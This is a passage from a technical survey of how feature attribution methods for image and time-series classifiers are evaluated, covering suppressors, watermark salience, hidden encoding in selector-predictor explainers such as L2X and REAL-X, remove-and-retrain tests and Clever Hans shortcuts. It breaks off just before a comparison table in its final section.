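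Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine a suppressor with an interaction. Two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance, d, are independent random numbers that average zero. The model receives

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best classifier removes the disturbance by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁ × s₂. Its gradient with respect to the three inputs is proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For example, if s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ gets the largest score of the three.

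Their method, PatternLocal, corrects such scores. It starts from a linear approximation of the model near the input, such as the one that LIME produces by altering the input in many ways and fitting a linear formula to the predictions. PatternLocal then measures how each feature varies with the output of that formula among nearby training examples:

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / Var(ỹ), with ỹ = w · x,

where w contains the weights of the linear formula. A further term stabilises the estimate when there are few examples. In the example above, ỹ = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Substituting the signals gives −s₁ + 2s₂, so the disturbance cancels out. Since x₃ consists only of the disturbance, it does not vary with ỹ and gets a score of zero, while x₁ and x₂ keep scores in the ratio −1 to 2.

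The calculation is exact for the whole population, but PatternLocal gives more weight to nearby examples. This can make the signals and the disturbance slightly correlated, so in practice the score is only approximately zero. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance, while LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave it a substantial amount.

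PatternLocal should not remove the border from the explanation of a 3. The method cancels noise that features share, and the border shares none with the other features because it is independent of the digit. If the linear formula near a 3 gives the border weight, the border will keep that weight as long as the nearby examples include both dark and bright borders. Near a 1, a correct formula gives the border no weight, so the border's score will be about zero.

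On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other methods on the XOR task. It also did best when the shapes moved against independent noise, but with smoothed noise the edge filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings by comparing heatmaps with the planted shapes on separate validation images, which nobody could do with real data. This probably gave PatternLocal an advantage, because it had more settings to tune than LIME and several other methods had none.

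Results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions, and lower is better for both. PatternLocal and LIME scored regions of the scan instead of individual pixels.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
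| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was worse than every method except LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only high scores, because people usually look only at the most important regions. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of any method, but 83% of the importance it assigned was still outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients assigned a smaller share outside the lesions, but its results varied greatly from scan to scan.

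### Watermarks and visual prominence

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to the input pixels, highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the heatmap seemed to show that the network had learned a shortcut. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues investigated whether a network that had not learned such a shortcut would produce a similar heatmap.

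They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the label. In the third condition, no training image had a watermark. The table shows how often each kind of network rates a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing would give 50%.

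| Training condition | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks' performance fell sharply when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three sets.

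Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps of the same test images with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark, and with one it was about 2 whichever way they had trained the network. The next table compares the confounded and balanced networks and gives the percentage of variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

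| Method | Whether the test image has a watermark | Whether training was confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks, and the difference was statistically significant. But it was too small for someone to tell from a single heatmap whether the network had learned the shortcut. The percentages in the last column are low partly because the total variation includes the large difference between images with and without a watermark. With that difference excluded from the total, they would still be only roughly 5–10%.

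The watermark's importance scores were highest in the networks trained without watermarks. These networks could not have learned to use it as a shortcut, but some of this importance may be genuine. They did slightly worse on images with watermarks, so the watermark must have affected some of their outputs.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, or how much a part of the image stands out through brightness or contrast. To test this further, they repeated the experiment with the numerical encoding of the colours reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it was not. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded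 and balanced networks, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more when the watermark was there.

This probably happens with Integrated Gradients because it multiplies an average gradient by the difference between each pixel and a reference image, which is usually all zeros. Pixels with values near zero then get little importance, even if the network relies on them. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods, all except Deconvolution, gave brightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not it had indicated the class in training.

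This study tested only one type of network, with the methods at their default settings. BlockMNIST also shows that salience cannot explain every attribution. Plain gradients, which were not among the five methods, did not highlight the line pattern there when the digit stayed at the top. The watermark may have influenced the confounded networks mainly when the animal was hard to recognise. The percentages cover all images, so they would make such an effect look smaller.

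A highlighted border is still weak evidence of a shortcut. These methods might highlight a bright border because it is large and uniform, even if the network did not use it, and might do so equally on a 1 and a 3. In the watermark study, the heatmaps barely distinguished the confounded networks from the balanced ones, but changing which test images had watermarks clearly did. The equivalent test for the bordered digits is to repaint the border and record the change in the network's prediction separately for each digit.

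### Must an important feature be associated with the label?

The experiments on suppressors count any importance given to a suppressor as an error, which not all researchers accept. Haufe and colleagues hold that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. According to their review, Shapley values, permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME and Integrated Gradients all lack it, although for Shapley values this may depend on how one defines the value of a set of features.

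They argue that people assume this property when they use attributions to check a model, make a scientific discovery or choose an intervention. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor, even though the model uses age only to adjust the blood pressure reading. A high score for a protected attribute such as sex might mean the model is removing the effect of sex from another feature.

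Zhang and colleagues instead call an attribution faithful if it identifies the features that influence the network's output, whatever their relation to the label. Engineers need this information because a model that subtracts one sensor's reading from another's will predict less accurately when either sensor fails. If the failed sensor were the suppressor, the one being subtracted, an explanation that left it out would hide the cause.

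The border on its own has no association with the label. Under the statistical association property, any importance given to the border of a 3 therefore counts as a false positive, even though the border determines the label of every 3. As with Turney's definitions, this would change if a bright border flipped the label of a 3 but not of an 8, although the rule for 3s would be the same.

Tests designed to penalise suppressors also have this problem. In the XOR task of XAI-TRIS, the T is bright equally often in both classes, so its pixels alone have no association with the label. The benchmark still counts them as important because its definition also includes features that are associated with the label "by construction". In the PatternLocal example, x₁ and x₂ are also each independent of the label, but a method is supposed to mark them and leave out x₃. Haufe and colleagues mention the hope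 that attributions could reveal diseases caused by complex interactions between unknown genes. If two such genes worked like the two coins, a method with the statistical association property could not mark either.

A feature could instead count as important if it is associated with the label once the other features are known. The border would then be important for a 3 and not for a 1, as it should be. But suppressors would also count as important. For example, if X₁ = Y − X₂, then X₂ determines the label once X₁ is known. The table compares the cases, assuming that the model is always right.

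| Feature | Associated with the label alone | Associated given the other features | Editing the input changes the output | Changing it in the world changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border of a 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Border of a 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Suppressor X₂ | no | yes | yes | no |

Only the last column distinguishes the border of a 3 from a suppressor, and the data may not be enough to fill it in. Suppose someone made the bordered digits by choosing a label and a border at random, then picking one of the five digits that fit both. All twenty combinations would be as common as before, but the border would affect only which digit appeared, not the label, much as age influences blood pressure in the medical example. As with the clerk's mislabelled digits, no attribution could reveal which way the data had been made.

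Faithfulness gives the right result for a network that has learned the exact rule, because repainting the border changes the output for a 3 but not for a 1. However, the standard must specify what kind of change counts as influence. Haufe and colleagues point out that changing X₂ in the world would also change X₁, and the two changes would cancel out in the output. Editing only the recorded value of X₂ would change the output. For the bordered digits, the two kinds of change have the same effect on the output if the border is part of the rule, since repainting a real border leaves the digit unchanged.

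## Explanations that omit the deciding feature, and removal tests that miss it

An explanation can also be a short list of features instead of a score for each one. For the bordered digits, the border belongs on the list for a 3 but not for a 1. Some methods train a neural network to produce such lists and judge each list by how well a second network can predict the label from it. This test can miss the omission of the feature that decides the label, because the two networks can predict well together without ever listing it.

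### Selectors and predictors

L2X, a method that Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, works this way. A selector network receives the whole input x and chooses a fixed number of features, S. A predictor network receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the answer Y of the model being explained. The aim is to maximise I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the answer. Because this is too hard to compute directly, L2X maximises

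E[log q(Y | x_S)],

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the answer. Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information.

L2X trains both networks together. Gradient-based training cannot handle an all-or-nothing choice of features, so L2X uses a smooth approximation during training. After training, the selector can explain a new input in a single step, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of model evaluations.

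INVASE, a similar method from 2019, lets the number of features vary and charges a price for each one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective of such methods as

E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)].

Here s records which features the selector chose, m(x, s) is the input with the others hidden, R(s) is a penalty that rises with the number of features chosen, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For INVASE, R(s) is the number of features chosen. L2X has no penalty, but its fixed limit on that number serves the same purpose.

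### A selection that carries the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST and let its selector pass only one pixel per image to the predictor. The predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, although the brightness of one pixel carries far too little information for that. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded it in the position of the chosen pixel, which the predictor had learned to decode.

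They prove that the joint objective favours such codes. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, that every additional feature raises the penalty, and that the predictor can distinguish hidden features from visible ones. The best joint solution then selects at most one feature per input. The selector must transmit log₂ K bits to identify one of K classes, which is 3.3 bits for ten digits. Choosing one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can transmit up to 9.6 bits. One pixel is therefore enough for perfect predictions, and selecting more would raise the penalty without improving them.

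A related lemma covers labels that the input does not fully determine. Each pattern of selected features can then encode a different set of class probabilities. Even a small table with eleven features allows 2,048 patterns, enough to encode these probabilities in detail.

If the digit and the border each count as one feature, one of the best joint solutions for the bordered digits is to select the border on every even image and nothing on every odd one. All the predictions would be correct, but the explanation of a 4 would contain the border, which is irrelevant there, and the explanation of a dark-bordered 3 would be empty.

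### Control flow features

A control flow feature only decides which other features determine the label. Jethani and colleagues give an example with eleven independent random features, x₁ to x₁₁. The label depends on x₁ to x₈ through one formula if x₁₁ is zero or more, and on x₄ to x₁₀ through another if x₁₁ is negative. A complete explanation would therefore include x₁₁ for every input.

The selector can read x₁₁ and then pass on only x₁ through x₈ or only x₄ through x₁₀. The predictor never receives x₁₁, but it can infer the branch from which features are visible and apply the right formula, so its predictions are as good as they would be with x₁₁. Leaving out x₁₁ makes the selection one feature shorter, which raises the objective by λ on every input under INVASE's penalty. At the optimum, the explanation therefore never contains x₁₁.

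Their second lemma extends this argument to any tree whose end points use different sets of features. If two branches used the same features in different formulas, the selection would no longer show which branch was taken, so the proof would not apply. Both lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

In the bordered digits, the border helps determine the label of a 3 or an 8 directly, so it is not a control flow feature. It would be one if every image contained two digits and the border determined which one gave the label. A jointly trained selector could then mark the left digit in some images and the right digit in others, without ever marking the border.

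Jethani and colleagues expect control flow features to be common in medicine. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal blood level of troponin is a sign of heart injury, and heart imaging is then the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that listed only the relevant scan would leave out the blood test that determined which scan was relevant.

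### Training the predictor on random selections

Their remedy, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor trains on random selections r, in which each feature is visible with probability ½ whatever the input, and maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, r))].

Because the pattern of hidden features now contains no information about the label, the predictor has to use the visible values. Ideally, it learns the true probability of each label given those values. The selector is trained to choose features that help this predictor. In the example with eleven features, a predictor that is given x₁ to x₈ but not x₁₁ cannot determine which formula applies, so including x₁₁ improves its predictions.

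The penalty can still exclude a deciding feature. On a 1, selecting the digit raises the predictor's probability for the correct label from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.69 to the objective (using natural logarithms). On a 3, the same gain requires selecting both the digit and the border, because neither helps alone. If λ were 0.5, REAL-X would ideally select the digit on a 1 but nothing on a 3. It would select both on a 3 only if λ were below 0.35.

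Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X on three artificial datasets in which the sign of x₁₁ determines which of two formulas produces the label. They also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly, to check that other training details did not explain the results. The table shows how often each method selected x₁₁.

| Dataset | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
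| First | 100% | 35.0% | 41.1% | 24.3% |
| Second | 100% | 24.5% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| Third | 100% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 61.5% |

The second lemma predicts 0% for the joint methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and to spare places in L2X's fixed-length lists. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE in the first dataset (10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3%).

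The predictors' own accuracy did not reveal the omissions. On the first dataset, INVASE's predictor was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X's 70.1%. To evaluate the explanations independently, Jethani and colleagues trained another network, EVAL-X, on random selections of features, then gave it the features each method had selected. EVAL-X was right 66.8% of the time with INVASE's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's.

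The differences were much larger on MNIST:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |

EVAL-X did little better than guessing when given the pixels L2X selected. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, which suggests that it had also learned a code. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit.

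The chest X-ray task was to identify which patients had an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right 54.0% of the time with the same selections. For BASE-X, the figures were 74.3% and 51.7%. About half the patients had the condition, so EVAL-X's accuracy was close to chance. REAL-X did better in this evaluation.

Two radiologists then examined the selections for 50 X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. The average rank (1 is best) was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

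The EVAL-X scores are not entirely independent evidence for REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor. The selection rates for x₁₁ are stronger evidence, because Jethani and colleagues knew the true rule. They also trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible selections in each artificial dataset, and REAL-X again scored highest. The radiologists judged whether a selection made medical sense, but a selection can make medical sense without showing what the network used.

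### Defining and detecting encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of these hidden codes, based on conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the choice of features helps predict the label even when the values of those features are known. When a selector marks the border only on even images, its choice helps predict the label even though the border's brightness doesn't. Omitting x₁₁ is also encoding, because the choice of x₁ to x₈ reveals which formula applies. Puli and colleagues also find that explanations written by language models encode.

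*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes label leakage, in which the selection reveals the label, from feature leakage, in which it reveals the values of features left out. L2X's single pixel is an example of label leakage, and the missing x₁₁ is one of feature leakage. The leakage between images that Shah and colleagues found in gradients is also called feature leakage, but it is a different problem.

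EVAL-X does not detect every code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of text classifiers by picking words based on how strongly they are associated with the predicted label. The method needed nothing from the classifier except its answer, yet EVAL-X did not flag explanations of 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). EVAL-X also missed a second scheme's explanations of 50 tokens or more. It probably missed these explanations because the chosen words do suggest the label. If a classifier called a mixed film review positive, a list of the review's favourable words would pass EVAL-X, even if the classifier had relied on something else.

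It is also unclear whether joint training has to produce codes. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) train the selector and predictor under a single objective, but they replace a proportion of each feature instead of hiding some features completely. They report that this avoids leakage and outperforms existing methods.

### Remove and retrain

Heatmaps raise the same problem when researchers test them by deleting pixels. If a heatmap is right, removing the pixels with the highest scores should make a network much less accurate. But accuracy may also drop because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels cut the network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch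 on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore has the following steps:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores, and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each attribution method and percentage.
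4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all twelve useless features were gone.

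Three common methods, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did poorly on three collections of photographs. Removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did much better than random removal.

Retraining introduces another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten digit, and the test paints them grey. The grey pixels still have the shape of the digit, so a retrained network can read it. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a good heatmap a bad score. In a test that keeps the selected pixels and hides the rest, the same effect favours explanations that encode the label in the locations of the pixels. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that retraining can reward such methods.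 *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias in ROAR's results related to how blurry the heatmaps are.

ROAR can also fail to detect that an explanation omits a conditional feature. The next table compares three explanations of a network that labels every bordered digit correctly. For each explanation, it gives the best possible accuracy in simplified versions of three tests, assuming that removed features leave no outline.

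| Features marked | Remove them and retrain | Keep only them and retrain | Keep only them, predictor trained on random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit, and the border on 3s and 8s | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The digit only | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The border on even images, nothing on odd ones | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Removal gives the first two explanations the same score, because the border is useless once the digit is gone. Keeping the marked features shows that the second explanation is incomplete but gives a perfect score to the code in the last row. Only the predictor trained on random selections distinguishes all three. ROAR itself removes the same share of pixels from every image, which rules out codes based on the number of marked pixels but not codes based on their positions.

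### Evidence that survives removal

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why common methods do poorly in ROAR. A heatmap explains one class, and a pixel gets a negative score if it counts against that class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. Many of these are informative because they belong to parts that several classes share.

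For example, suppose 1s and 7s are equally common, and a vertical stroke appears in every 1, in 60% of 7s, and in no other digit. An image with the stroke is then a 7 with probability 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5%. Suppose also that heatmaps give the stroke a positive score in a 1 but a negative score in a 7, where it is evidence for the wrong digit. ROAR then removes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s, so every altered image that still has it is a 7.

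Cai and colleagues prove that the information in such shared features rises after removal. The proof uses an approximation and assumes the shared feature is more common than the class in question, so it doesn't cover every case.

They also show that a feature can get a negative score even if it supports the class. Image classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert these scores to probabilities that add up to 1. If a pixel raises the raw score of "7" by 1 and the raw score of every other digit by 2, the probability of "7" falls.

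To avoid the problem, Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks when 90% of the pixels are missing. The second dataset, CIFAR10, contains small colour photographs.

| Ranking | MNIST, highest removed | MNIST, highest kept | CIFAR10, highest removed | CIFAR10, highest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
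| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 74.1% | 72.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% |

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients is the worst method if the test removes the highest-ranked pixels and the best if it keeps them. On CIFAR10, when gradients or SmoothGrad ranked the pixels, networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked 10% were slightly more accurate than those retrained on only the highest-ranked 10%. This fits the explanation that pixels with strongly negative scores are informative. But the retrained networks could also have learned from the positions of the remaining pixels in both tests.

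Cai and colleagues consider their tests more reliable partly because Integrated Gradients came first, as they expected from its theory. This is weak support, because such a test is meant to find out which method is best. Their tests also work by keeping pixels, and L2X passed that kind of test with a single pixel.

A further variant leaves less room for learning a code because it adjusts only the original network's last layer, using 10% of the training images. On MNIST, accuracy with the top 10% of pixels was 96.5% for Integrated Gradients and 32.9% for random pixels. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, so strongly negative pixels no longer remain. In this test, removing pixels by their Integrated Gradients scores reduced MNIST accuracy to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. But on CIFAR10, none of the three methods did better than random removal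 there.

In tests on larger networks, Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but no better than random on SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues discuss two possible causes, one of which is an interaction between features. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², a line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through points where x₁ = x₂ and the gradient is zero. Both features therefore get a score of zero, although changing either one alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

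### Evaluation scores that differ by class

Researchers usually average the results of removal tests over all classes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that the effect of altering the points these methods ranked highly could vary substantially between classes. Ways of altering the data that looked more effective on average often produced larger differences between classes.

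The same researchers followed this up with artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated series of 150 measurements, each with a pattern such as a pulse or a sine wave at a random position in noise. Both classes had the same pattern, but it was twice as strong or twice as long in one of them. They trained two kinds of network and explained the networks' predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients and a method that hides parts of the input.

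They scored each explanation in two ways. One score measured how well the highly ranked points matched the position of the pattern. The other, the degradation score, involved no retraining:

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (P_lowest,i − P_highest,i).

P_lowest,i is the network's probability for the class after replacing the i lowest-ranked points, and P_highest,i is that probability after replacing the i highest-ranked points instead. A positive score means the highly ranked points affect the network's output more than the low-ranked ones.

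The two scores usually favoured opposite classes. The explanations matched the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for the other class in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

An average over the two classes can therefore describe neither. For one network trained on sine waves of different strengths, Integrated Gradients had a degradation score of 0.78 for the weaker waves and −0.07 for the stronger ones when the test replaced points with zeros. The negative score means that, for the stronger waves, replacing the highest-ranked points affected the prediction slightly less than replacing the lowest-ranked ones. The average of the two scores, 0.36, would suggest a moderately good method. Yet the attributions matched the pattern better for the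 stronger waves (0.26 against 0.17).

The experiments show that differences in strength or length are enough to produce such disagreements, but not exactly how. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a pattern from a few points, such as where the signal level changes. An explanation that marked only those points would be faithful to the network but match the full pattern poorly.

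Scoring each class separately would not help with the bordered digits, because 3s and 8s make up a fifth of both classes. A method that always marked the digit and never the border would give complete explanations for 80% of the images in each class and incomplete ones for every 3 and 8.

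## Conditional shortcuts in models trained on natural images

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs for training and testing image classifiers on twenty classes, such as horse, boat and aeroplane. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually because they came from the same online archive, but nobody seems to have noticed for almost a decade. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how heatmaps revealed the tag.

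A Fisher vector classifier and a neural network pretrained on ImageNet were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above others) of 80.5% and 81.6%. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises edges and textures in eight areas of the image and adds up weighted evidence from them. In LRP heatmaps, the neural network's evidence was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly on the tag.

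Editing the photographs confirmed the difference. Removing the tag from one horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the neural network's prediction. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label the picture as a horse.

The tag is a shortcut, but it may not be a conditional feature. Showing that it is conditional would require adding it to many kinds of picture and finding some where it has no effect. A model that adds up evidence might raise its horse score by a similar amount for every tagged picture, but this would change the answer only when the score was already near the threshold.

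### Relevance outside the object

To compare whole classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. For each image, they calculated

μ = (mean relevance outside the boxes) / (mean relevance inside the boxes),

counting only pixels with positive relevance, and then averaged μ over the images of each class. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the neural network, particularly for boats and aeroplanes. It recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and a boat that hid the water could even count as evidence against "boat". The neural network's ratios were relatively high for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same photographs.

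Because μ compares averages per pixel, most of the relevance can be outside the object even when μ is below 1. If the object fills 20% of an image, every pixel has positive relevance and μ is 0.5, then two-thirds of the relevance is outside the object, because the background is four times as large.

As with other class averages, a high value could come from every image or from only a few. Averaging the heatmaps themselves preserves more information. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for horses highlighted the corner with the tag, but it could not show that the model relied on different features in different images.

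### Clustering heatmaps within a class

To separate these strategies, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting network of links into clusters.
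4. Look for signs that the clusters are well separated, and inspect those clusters by eye.

The third and fourth steps use a matrix, L = D − W. The entry of W for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. D lists the number of links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which let them compare classes of different sizes.

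SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other equipment from riding events. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the neural network's heatmaps, did not separate the pictures this way.

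The two tag clusters show that a single strategy can produce more than one cluster. The model used the same tag in both, but the tag's position in the resized heatmap depended on the shape of the picture. Likewise, clustering the heatmaps of the odd class in the bordered digits would separate 1s from 7s because they look different. Clustering would help find the border rule only if the heatmaps marked the border on 3s and 8s but not on other digits, and the 2026 experiments with planted watermarks give reason to doubt that they would.

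SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence for "aeroplane". Looking through heatmaps for all twenty classes had not revealed this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, so the finding doesn't depend on the heatmaps alone.

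### Small sets of pixels that are sufficient

Instead of scoring every pixel, one can search for a small set that is enough for a confident prediction. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* describes a search for a minimal set of pixels S such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f_c is the network's probability for class c, x_S is the image with all pixels outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal reduces the network's confidence least. The pixels that stay unmasked longest form the set.

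On CIFAR-10, three types of network needed on average less than 5% of an image (about 50 pixels) to be 99% confident. The researchers then kept 5% of each image and masked the rest. The table compares the original networks' accuracy on these masked images with that of new networks trained and tested on them.

| Network | Full images | Original network, chosen 5% | Original network, random 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
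|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. Four people who looked at 100 of the masked images classified 19.2% correctly, whereas people recognise about 94% of the full images.

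The researchers conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns that networks can exploit. But the pixels' positions may also encode the class, as the position of L2X's single pixel did, because the search kept pixels that supported the original network's prediction, which was usually correct. Comparing the results with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because random positions don't encode the class.

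The chosen pixels were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own chosen pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different starting point, had only 25.8% accuracy on them. The researchers take this to mean that many different patterns are available in the images.

For ImageNet, testing pixels one at a time would take too long, so the researchers used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at once. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image's borders. In a picture of a pizza, for example, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. New networks trained and tested on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

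The paper describes this as showing that border pixels are sufficient for training and testing. However, the search could select pixels from anywhere in the image, and not all of those it selected were on the border. Their location also depends on the search method. The faster method favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 too, while the slower one generally did not. The slower method did produce a cluster along the bottom border for ResNet20, but only because of how it broke ties between equally dispensable pixels.

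### Sufficient pixels may not be needed

Even if the border alone produces the right answer, the network may not need it when the object is visible. Suppose a network answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow or a pasture. In a photograph of a cow in a pasture, either one is enough to produce that answer. The table compares this network with three others.

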